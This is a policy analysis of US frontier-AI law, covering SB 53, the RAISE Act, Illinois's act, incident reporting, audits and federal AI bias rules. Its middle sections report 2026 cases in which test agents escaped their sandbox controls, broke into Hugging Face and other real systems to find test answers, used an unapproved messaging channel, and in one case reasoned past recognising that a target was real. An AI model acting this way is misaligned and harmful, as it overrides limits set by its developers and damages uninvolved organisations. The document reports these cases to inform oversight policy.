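- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

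The first of these is so narrow that a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of the world's best model without triggering a report, if nobody was hurt.

### Biden's definition, clause by clause

The table lists the parts of Executive Order 14110 that identified dangerous models and shows how much of each remains in the state laws. The three states have a single column because they share the relevant definitions.

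| Subject | Executive Order 14110 | California, New York and Illinois | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts | Provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon | Changed |
| Cyberattack | Enables powerful attacks by automated discovery and exploitation of flaws | Carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight | Changed |
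| Loss of control | Evades human control or oversight by deception or obfuscation | Evades the control of its developer or user, by any means | Changed |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations, as an interim test | More than 10^26 operations, as the definition | Identical number, changed role |
| Biological models | A lower threshold of 10^23 operations | No separate threshold | Missing |
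| Computing clusters | Owners report large clusters | No equivalent | Missing |
| Dangerous ability | Part of the definition of a covered model | Developers set their own thresholds for it | Missing from the definition |
| Other crimes | Not mentioned | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model | New |
| Size of the harm | A "serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health or safety | More than 50 people or $1 billion | New |
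| Size of the company | Not mentioned | Full duties only above $500 million in revenue | New |

The compute threshold is the part of the old definition that most clearly survives in the state laws. Biden's order and the state laws all refer to "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The state drafters kept this wording after the federal government had abandoned it. They could have chosen another number or another measure, such as the cost of training, which SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act had used.

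The threshold also matters more in the state laws, because it decides which models they cover. In Biden's order it was a stopgap. Anderljung and colleagues had warned that better algorithms would let dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold. California's law partly addresses this by requiring the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can change the definition. The laws also count later training, which closes the loophole Anderljung and colleagues had seen for models just under the threshold.

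On weapons, Biden's definition was based on whether a model lowered barriers for non-experts, while the state laws are based on whether it gives expert-level assistance. A model that helped a trained virologist solve a hard problem could meet the state test, even though it might not have lowered any barrier for non-experts. A model that explained published methods to an amateur might have met the federal test, but the states exclude information that is publicly available in a similar form.

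The change on hacking is larger. Biden's order defined the danger by the model's ability to find and exploit flaws, whoever was directing it. The state definition requires conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so it probably wouldn't cover a criminal gang directing a model step by step through an attack on a chain of hospitals. Trump's order of June 2026 and CAISI's tests are mostly about this kind of attacker. The federal and state governments both still treat cyberattack as a danger, but they now mean somewhat different things by it.

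Loss of control gained the most coverage. The state definition, unlike the federal one, also covers a model that openly escapes control. Deception has moved to the list of incidents, and it is the only one that a developer may have to report before anyone has been harmed. Large developers must also explain how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The statutes set a high bar for catastrophic risk, but they contain more text on loss of control than Biden's order did, even though the subject nearly disappeared from federal policy in 2025.

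### Which companies the laws cover

Suppose a hypothetical company, Larkspur, trains a language model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage passes the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does, so the model is a frontier model. Larkspur is therefore a frontier developer, but its revenue of $320 million last year was too low to make it a large one.

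| Invented developer | Training operations | Revenue last year | Biden's reporting duty | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur | 1.1 × 10^26 | $320 million | Yes, if later training counts | Basic duties |
| Larkspur under a parent company | 1.1 × 10^26 | $570 million combined | Yes, if later training counts | Full duties |
| A laboratory with a model of virus genomes | 5 × 10^24 | $20 million | Yes | Not covered |
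| A bank with its own chatbot | 10^24 | $40 billion | No | Not covered |

On its own, Larkspur must publish a short report with each new frontier model, listing facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to publish a safety framework or summarize its risk tests.

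All three states apply their main civil penalties only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one must report an incident but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't. Biden's order had no revenue test, so a small company with a huge model had the same reporting duty as Google.

The virus laboratory example shows what the states lost by dropping the lower threshold for biological models. A model trained on genetic sequences could be dangerous even if its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Newsom's veto message had made a similar point about small, specialized models in general. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law.

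### From confidential reports to public promises

Biden's order required confidential reports to the Department of Commerce. The state laws make developers publish much more but give officials less advance information.

The statutes require a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside testers. By the time it releases a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally, every three months unless it adopts another schedule.

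The state laws let each company choose its own thresholds and tests, whereas Biden's order named specific dangers for developers to report on. But a developer that ignores its own framework is breaking state law. The promises companies made to Biden in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 carried no such legal obligation.

This gives developers an incentive to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate than precise ones. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* is meant to limit the problem with slightly different wording, asking the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject.

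| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it occurred | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it occurred |
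| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration by large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protections in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

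In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these fines. For a company that barely passes the $500 million revenue test, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The $30 million fine in the original RAISE Act would have been 6 percent.

New York's and California's deadlines for reporting the same incident could fall three weeks apart. Suppose Larkspur's model, during ordinary programming work, turns off part of the company's monitoring and falsifies the record. Engineers have good reason to believe this on Monday, March 1, 2027, and prove it on March 10. If the behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, New York's deadline is March 4. On the reading in Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), California's law covers only cases where the developer has "definitive knowledge of an incident", so its deadline could be as late as March 25. If the model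 had done the same thing in a test meant to provoke it, Larkspur would not have to report it in any of the three states.

Illinois comes closest to independent checking. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate engrossed (prepared for its final vote), bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. Auditors see the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of their report within 30 days. The audit must cover whether the developer met its duties on frameworks and disclosure, but it need not cover how the developer handled incident reports. Auditors also do not have to judge whether the framework is adequate or the model is safe.

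New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the office's costs. This resembles licensing, but the laws give officials no power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. The statement mainly covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

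These laws restored some of what the federal government gave up in January 2025. A large developer whose tests show that its new model could help with a biological weapon must now publish a summary of that result, though it may redact details for public safety. It can publish the summary on the day of release, which leaves the state no time to prepare, and the state has no power to object. None of the laws has an equivalent of CAISI's testing, because none gives officials access to a model before release.

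### The first year

Of the three laws, only SB 53 has a record, and most of it is still confidential. California exempts incident reports, internal risk summaries and whistleblower reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized information about incidents every year, beginning in January 2027. Until then, no official count will show how many incidents developers have reported.

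SB 53's best-documented effect is on other legislatures. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, credits it with inspiring the New York and Illinois frameworks, and the statutes confirm this.

According to the same report, a year after the law passed California still had to settle basic questions about which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. Ziosi and colleagues also wanted the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure that developers reported enough about serious incidents. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the first break-ins by AI companies' own models in 2026.

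The report's list of contributors also shows how small the field remains. Two members of its writing group worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the organizations behind the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group, had moved to Anthropic by the time the report came out. Another contributor had joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. Such moves bring expertise into government, but they also mean that many people who can judge the law have worked for its supporters or the companies it covers.

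California has started to create a market for AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. According to Moses, SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of government-approved auditors, with criteria due by May 2027, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029. In November 2026, Governor Newsom announced next steps on mandatory safety standards, following an order he had issued in September (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

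New York spent 2026 setting up offices to administer and enforce its law, the RAISE Act. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit in the Department of Financial Services, got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On November 10 it opened a registration portal, where large developers have until January 1, 2027, to register. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that James had chosen Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead the unit and was still hiring.

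These offices make the framing harder to remove. Their staff will have to decide what "evading the control" of a developer means in real cases, and in New York large developers will pay for the work. The US AI Safety Institute had no founding statute and no funding from developers.

### Is disclosure too little or too much?

Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks California's disclosure requirements are too weak. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The statute largely supports this prediction. It creates no inspectors and requires no audit, so officials have little means of finding out whether a company follows its published framework.

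Whistleblowers could fill part of the gap, but SB 53's new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traced this limit to late amendments. A programmer outside that group who sees that the company has skipped its safety tests would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Moses, who wants more outside evaluators, objects that companies write most of the disclosures themselves and that their risk reports consistently underestimate threats.

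Other critics think the states have gone too far. The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects to the authority the act gives the attorney general and state agencies. Even the amended law provides some basis for this objection, since it lets DIGIT consider additional reporting and publication requirements without returning to the legislature. But the law no longer bans unreasonably risky models, a ban that would have given officials much more power over companies.

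A related complaint is that the states are duplicating each other's work. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warned of an "emerging patchwork". A developer may have to report one incident to three governments on two deadlines. The duplication is less serious for the main documents, since California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company could write one framework for all three states, report every incident within 72 hours and hire one auditor for Illinois.

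All three laws also let the state accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, if the federal rules are at least as strict. Illinois would also require equivalent audits. None of Trump's orders on AI had created a federal duty to report incidents by December 2026.

The objection that the laws are premature is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows which precautions will work on models that do not exist yet. Ziosi and colleagues accept that acting too early can lock in ineffective policies, but they defend disclosure as a way to collect the evidence that better rules need. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, similarly calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This defense works only if the evidence reaches people who can use it.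 California's first incident report, due in 2027, will be an early test, but the state combines and anonymizes the information, so even a good report may not reveal which company's model caused an incident.

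## What happened to the worry that AI could escape human control?

Throughout the reversal, federal officials kept testing whether models could help with weapons or hacking attacks, but they mostly stopped mentioning loss of control, the danger that a model might act against its own developer. State legislators continued to address that danger and gave it more legal text than Biden had. Loss of control became a political issue again after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems.

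### Dropped in Washington, kept in the states

Biden's order listed a model's "evasion of human control or oversight" as one of three routes to harm, but that definition lapsed when the order was revoked in January 2025. Five months later, Commerce Secretary Lutnick did not include loss of control in his list of "demonstrable risks" for CAISI to study. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended research on AI control, but mainly to make models reliable enough for defense and other critical uses. For most of the next year, the White House supported some of the research needed to keep models under human control, but did not describe a model escaping that control as a danger.

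On June 5, 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which calls for AI systems that are "steerable, and controllable". He signed it more than six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so the breaches cannot explain it. But the phrase is weak evidence of a worry about escape. A presidential memorandum instructs agencies and does not by itself bind developers. "Controllable" may also have referred to commercial restrictions, since the government was in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and a general might call a model uncontrollable because its maker limits what it will do. Trump's order on model testing, signed three days before the memorandum, dealt only with hacking.

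Three states wrote this worry into law. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as arising in one of three ways, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois had adopted the same definition by July 6, 2026. All three governors signed their laws before any developer had disclosed a breach like those that came later.

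### The breaches of summer 2026

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on July 16, 2026, that it had found and stopped an AI agent inside its systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the next day its investigators connected the intrusion to agents the company had been testing. OpenAI (2026) told the public on July 21, calling the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident".

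The agents had been taking an internal test of hacking ability, with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure everything they could do. They were not supposed to have internet access, but they got around the controls, broke into Hugging Face and searched for the answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

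The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face and used accounts on four other services. They also took over part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. OpenAI said that its own customers' data was unaffected and that it had found nothing else as severe.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation but said no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. Delangue's company promotes open AI, so this was also an argument for its business. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had described a separate case a day earlier, in which it paused an unreleased model that had left its isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

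A month later, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and its models' actions "misaligned" with their assigned tasks. It also revealed that the trouble had started by late May, when an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unapproved channel and cases of forbidden internet access. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how important these findings were, and the tests resumed.

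The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and within a day it had found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems during a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, dates the earliest to April. In the most serious, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Another incident affected a security company.

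Anthropic had contacted two of the three organizations by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In September the company disclosed a fourth case of a model entering outside systems without permission (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

No government test or reporting rule revealed any of this. Hugging Face caught the intruder itself, and OpenAI then traced the intrusion to its own test. Anthropic found its cases only by reviewing old records, up to three months after the event.

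### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach

In this breach, the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evaded their developer's control. These are two of SB 53's three routes to catastrophic risk. But the law requires a report only after a "critical safety incident", and the breach did not meet most of the conditions for the four kinds of incident.

| What SB 53 requires a developer to report | The Hugging Face breach |
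|---|---|
| Access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | Nothing near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt |
| Deception of the developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

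The clause on deception comes closest to covering the breach because it requires no injury. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, so the exception for tests that provoke deception arguably did not apply. But the company could have argued that a model looking for a way through a barrier isn't deceiving anyone, or that cheating on a test does not show a higher risk of mass death. California officials concluded that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho.

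The drafters seem to have been thinking mainly of models already in use. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's "post-deployment impacts", but OpenAI never planned to deploy the main model in the Hugging Face breach. The law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but those summaries need not describe a particular event.

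If a wider definition had counted forbidden internet access as an incident, the 15 days that developers have to report one would have begun in late May. The Office of Emergency Services would have had a report by the middle of June, about four weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. Officials there may well have missed its significance, as OpenAI's managers did, but having to write the report might have brought the matter to the managers' attention. The wider definition would have made little difference to the public announcement, which OpenAI made two days after its alarm.

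State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, concluded that the governor should have signed the earlier bill. His argument is reasonable on outside checks, because the vetoed bill required annual audits. It is weaker on shutdown, because OpenAI was able to stop the test on July 19 without any law requiring that ability, and the failure was in not noticing the problem in time.

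OpenAI also wanted a stronger law, and in August it asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law the year before. By August the company had published more about the breach than California would probably have demanded, so a reporting rule would burden it little and would also bind competitors that had published nothing.

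### Newsom's order and the two audit laws

Newsom's answer was to add to SB 53. On September 18, 2026, he signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents that worked "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat security protocols. A governor cannot rewrite a statute by order, so he gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes. It was to work with outside experts and consider at least four:

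- requiring large frontier developers to let independent verification organizations work inside their laboratories and carry out periodic audits
- having such organizations verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an outside organization would keep checking
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", among them those that developers had recently reported.

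The announcement from Newsom's office, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), refers to proposals for outsiders to write companies' safety plans, but the order itself mentions only verifying them. The difference matters because an auditor who writes a plan cannot judge it impartially.

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. The clearest case is the kill switch, which SB 53 had dropped. According to an analysis of a July 2025 draft for the California State Assembly, companies would only have to disclose something about their ability to shut down, not maintain that ability.

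The independent organizations are certified under State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, one of two auditing laws that Newsom had signed earlier in September. They must have enough technical expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend remedies. The other law, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

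The two kinds of reviewer could reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Suppose a developer reviews its test records once a month, as its safety framework promises. Between two reviews, an agent escapes from a test and spends three weeks on the internet. An auditor who checks only compliance could find that the company kept its promise. A verification organization could still conclude that monthly reviews are too infrequent for such a model and recommend constant monitoring.

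Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone. The first two items on Newsom's list matter because they would require companies to use a market they could otherwise ignore. Newsom also set deadlines for the agency, which must publish SB 813's criteria and application procedures by May 1, 2027, and complete its first tasks under AB 1405 by December 1, 2027.

### The November recommendations

The state published its recommendations on November 18, and they went further than Newsom's list. The SB 53 column in the table shows the law as it stood.

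| Subject | SB 53 | Options in Newsom's September order | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each developer writes its own | Outsiders verify developers' documents | The state sets a baseline for all AI companies |
| Outside checks | None required | Verifiers inside large developers' laboratories | Independent testing throughout training, development and deployment |
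| Shutdown | No requirement | A verified kill switch | Verified shutdown protocols, and power for the state to order a shutdown |
| Incident reports | Mostly after death or injury | A range of loss-of-control incidents | Expanded reporting |
| AI that designs its successor | No limit | Not on the list | Power to cap its development and use |

The last row concerns recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The Governor of California warned that this could lead to "a loss of human visibility into and control of" AI development. The 2023 definition by Biden's drafters described one model hiding what it was doing, whereas the November recommendations also concern a research process that people can no longer follow.

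The proposal for standards that apply to all AI companies also addresses Newsom's own 2024 objection that Wiener's bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Depending on what the standards require, the proposal could weaken the framing that singles out the most capable models while strengthening the framing about human control of AI.

A shutdown power is most useful when officials know something has gone wrong and the developer refuses to act, and neither was true in July. It would also do little about open-weight models, since people who have downloaded a copy can keep running it whatever the developer does. Wider incident reporting and verifiers who can see a laboratory's test records would have addressed the failure at OpenAI more directly.

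Four outside experts advised on the report, including Rob Reich of Stanford, a former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation that month, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, published a week before the recommendations, also urged California to prepare for recursive self-improvement and to ensure that officials hear about serious incidents.

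### Did the framing survive in Washington, or did events revive it?

Newsom's office wrote on September 18 that "the federal government has done nothing" in response to the breaches. Newsom was campaigning against Trump's AI policy, and the claim was soon out of date, though it was true that no federal law required companies to report such incidents. Eleven days later, Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord, which covers such break-ins. In October the federal task force included model control in its report on AI risk, and by December Trump himself was calling for some care.

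One could argue from the documents that the framing had survived in Washington all along. The Action Plan recommended research on control in 2025, and Trump asked for controllable systems before the Hugging Face breach became public. Some work may also have continued out of public view at CAISI, where Paul Christiano was still head of AI safety.

The evidence that the worry lapsed is stronger. Between January 2025 and the breaches, the main federal documents on AI risk repeatedly mentioned weapons and hacking but did not list a model's escape from its developer as a danger. CAISI's July 2026 reports on two Chinese models included no test for deception or self-copying. An official who wanted to work on loss of control in those months would have had to call it reliability research or AI agent security. After July, the White House asked companies for controls against events like the breaches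 and commissioned a study of loss of control. The timing suggests that the breaches caused the change, though the accord also covered cyber, biological and chemical risks and might have come about without the breaches.

The framing survived in the states because legislators had put it into law before the breaches. Events then showed how little the law required. But part of the later response had already begun, since McNerney and Bauer-Kahan had introduced their verification and auditing bills in early 2025.

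The revival in Washington also drew on existing ideas. "Alignment", the term in the accord, came from AI safety research. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which specialize in risks from advanced AI, to investigate its models' behavior independently, and Anthropic planned a similar review with METR. Officials could have seen a breach by itself as only a computer security problem, but these companies and researchers gave them a second way to describe it.

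### Misaligned models or careless engineering?

Some would say the worry that AI could escape human control was only about a computer security problem. "Loss of control" can mean that a model pursues aims its developer never intended, or that a company left a test machine connected to the internet. Ordinary engineering can fix the second problem, and a government that treats it as evidence of the first may pass the wrong laws.

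Anthropic's account of its own breaches supports this objection. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where they could look for the hidden piece of information. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and setup around a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the facts it published are mostly consistent with it.

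The setup alone does not seem to explain the three incidents, because different models behaved differently once they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that a company's system was real in all four runs that reached it, but this did not make it stop. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its planned action would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and ended the attack. This evidence is only suggestive, since Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled experiment.

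The OpenAI case is harder to blame on an open connection, because the agents had to defeat working controls to get out. One of them noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but prioritized the solution. Even so, OpenAI found several causes in its own methods. Training had rewarded some kinds of cheating, and none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, which made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents were trying to finish the work OpenAI had given them, with no secret plan, but they ignored the limits on how they could do it.

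That is still close to what policymakers meant by the term. Neither Biden's definition nor the one in the state laws depends on a model's ultimate goals. Regulators can also require reports without settling what those goals are. US airlines must report a flight control failure even if the plane lands safely and before anyone knows the cause, because investigators need the report to find it.

The objection does show that a new rule's wording will matter. If California counted every faulty test environment as loss of control, its emergency office could receive hundreds of trivial reports. A rule limited to models that enter someone else's systems without permission would have covered both companies' breaches and excluded most routine faults, but it might also have left out the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May.

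## What happened to discrimination and misinformation as AI safety concerns?

Loss of control returned to federal policy within two years of Trump revoking Biden's order, but discrimination by AI systems did not, even though the order had covered it at much greater length. Trump's White House condemned concern about AI discrimination as ideology, and Colorado repealed the most ambitious state law addressing it before the law took effect. Misinformation fared even worse as a policy concern. However, some civil rights safeguards survived inside the federal government under a different name.

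### What Biden's order set in motion

Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), gave civil rights work to many agencies. The Attorney General had a year to report on AI in sentencing, bail, parole and police surveillance. The Department of Health and Human Services was to write a plan for states that use algorithms to run public benefits, so that people would know about the system and could appeal to a human reviewer. The Department of Labor was to advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI. The order only encouraged independent regulators, such as the one that protects borrowers, to act.

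The order's practical measure against disinformation was to help people recognize synthetic content, meaning text, images or sound that AI has made or heavily altered. It placed this work under safety and security, alongside the rules on dangerous models. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on ways to label and detect such content, and to stop AI from producing sexual images of children or of real adults without their consent. Commerce then had 180 days to write guidance, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had another 180 to tell agencies how to label their own material. The last deadline fell in June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order.

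### A new meaning for "bias"

In its January 2025 order on AI, the White House called for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It explained what it meant in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), or Executive Order 14319, issued on July 23, the day it published the Action Plan. The July order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI". Its examples include a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures, and one that put avoiding "misgendering" above preventing a nuclear apocalypse.

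The complaint had some basis. Google had paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024 because of historical errors of this kind, which came from an attempt to correct an older bias. But the order's list of concepts that developers should keep out of models includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism," which many civil rights advocates use to explain discrimination.

| | Biden's order | Trump's order on "woke AI" |
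|---|---|---|
| Systems | Any AI in use | Large language models that agencies buy |
| Harm | Unfair treatment in jobs, housing, health care and justice | Inaccurate or politically slanted answers |
| Cause | Mostly careless design or use | Developers who build in an ideology |
| Remedy | Existing civil rights law and new guidance | Conditions in federal contracts |

In Stone's terms, the cause changed from inadvertent to intentional. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking partly overlaps with the concern about misinformation, since it covers accurate answers and honesty about uncertainty, but it doesn't address people who use an accurate model to write propaganda.

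OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo dated December 11, turned the principles into contract terms. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. They must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad answers, and a document that typically summarizes the model's training, known risks and test scores. They can also ask about red-teaming and request the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask the same question about a Democrat and a Republican and compare the answers. Researchers who study hiring discrimination use the same method when they give a program two résumés that differ only in the applicant's name.

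Agencies can also ask whether a developer changed its model to comply with any other government's rules, which would include a state's law on discrimination. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract and, under Trump's order, must then pay for removing the model.

The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* described the memo as requiring vendors to measure and disclose political bias. This requirement is one of the firmer federal demands on AI developers since the reversal, though it binds only companies that sell to the government. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and puts little scrutiny on existing contracts. The text supports the second objection, because agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable" until they extend them. The memo exempts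 national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

### The revision of the NIST framework

The AI Action Plan also directed NIST to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Congress had asked for the guide in a 2020 law, and NIST published it in January 2023, nine months before Biden's order.

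More than a year later, NIST had not finished the revision. In August 2026, the web version of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carried a notice that a revision was in progress, with the old text still below it. That text said that AI systems can "amplify, perpetuate, or exacerbate inequitable or undesirable outcomes" and that a trustworthy system is fair, "with their harmful biases managed". In July, NIST was still advising organizations to prioritize "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when they manage AI risks.

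On September 30, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence", NIST updated the topic page now called *Super intelligence* (2017). The page still listed the framework under its original title. The agency could change a name quickly, but no revised framework appears to have come out by early December.

The delay is weak evidence that NIST was resisting, because a careful rewrite could take as long as the first version, which NIST says took three workshops and two public drafts. Meanwhile, the agency worked on other subjects. In April 2026 it announced on the guide's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, that it was planning a supplement on critical infrastructure, and in November NIST (2026) published a draft report on attacks against AI agents. Both fit the administration's interest in security.

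A revision that fully complied with the instruction might still leave much of the text unchanged, because the instruction lists three subjects and neither "fairness" nor "harmful bias" is among them.

### High-impact AI in federal agencies

The civil rights framing survived best in the rules for the government's own use of AI. OMB issued the first set in March 2024 and replaced it in April 2025. The White House and FedScoop gave different accounts of how much changed. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares the two texts in detail and finds that most of the structure remained. Friedler had worked on the first memo in Biden's White House, so she had a reason to look for a lasting influence, but the passages quoted in the paper support its finding.

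Biden's memo had one category for AI that affects safety and another for AI that affects rights. Its replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), merged them into "high-impact AI", which still includes systems with a significant effect on civil rights, privacy, or access to housing, education and government services. Agencies must follow minimum risk-management practices for these systems or stop using them. In the new memo, OMB's director promised "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) likewise justified the category by citing possible effects on "the rights or safety of the American people".

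A compute threshold exempts smaller systems, but both memos state that no system is too simple to count as AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, sorts patients by risk with logistic regression, a statistical method far older than modern AI. The memos still treat this as AI, and an error could affect a veteran's care.

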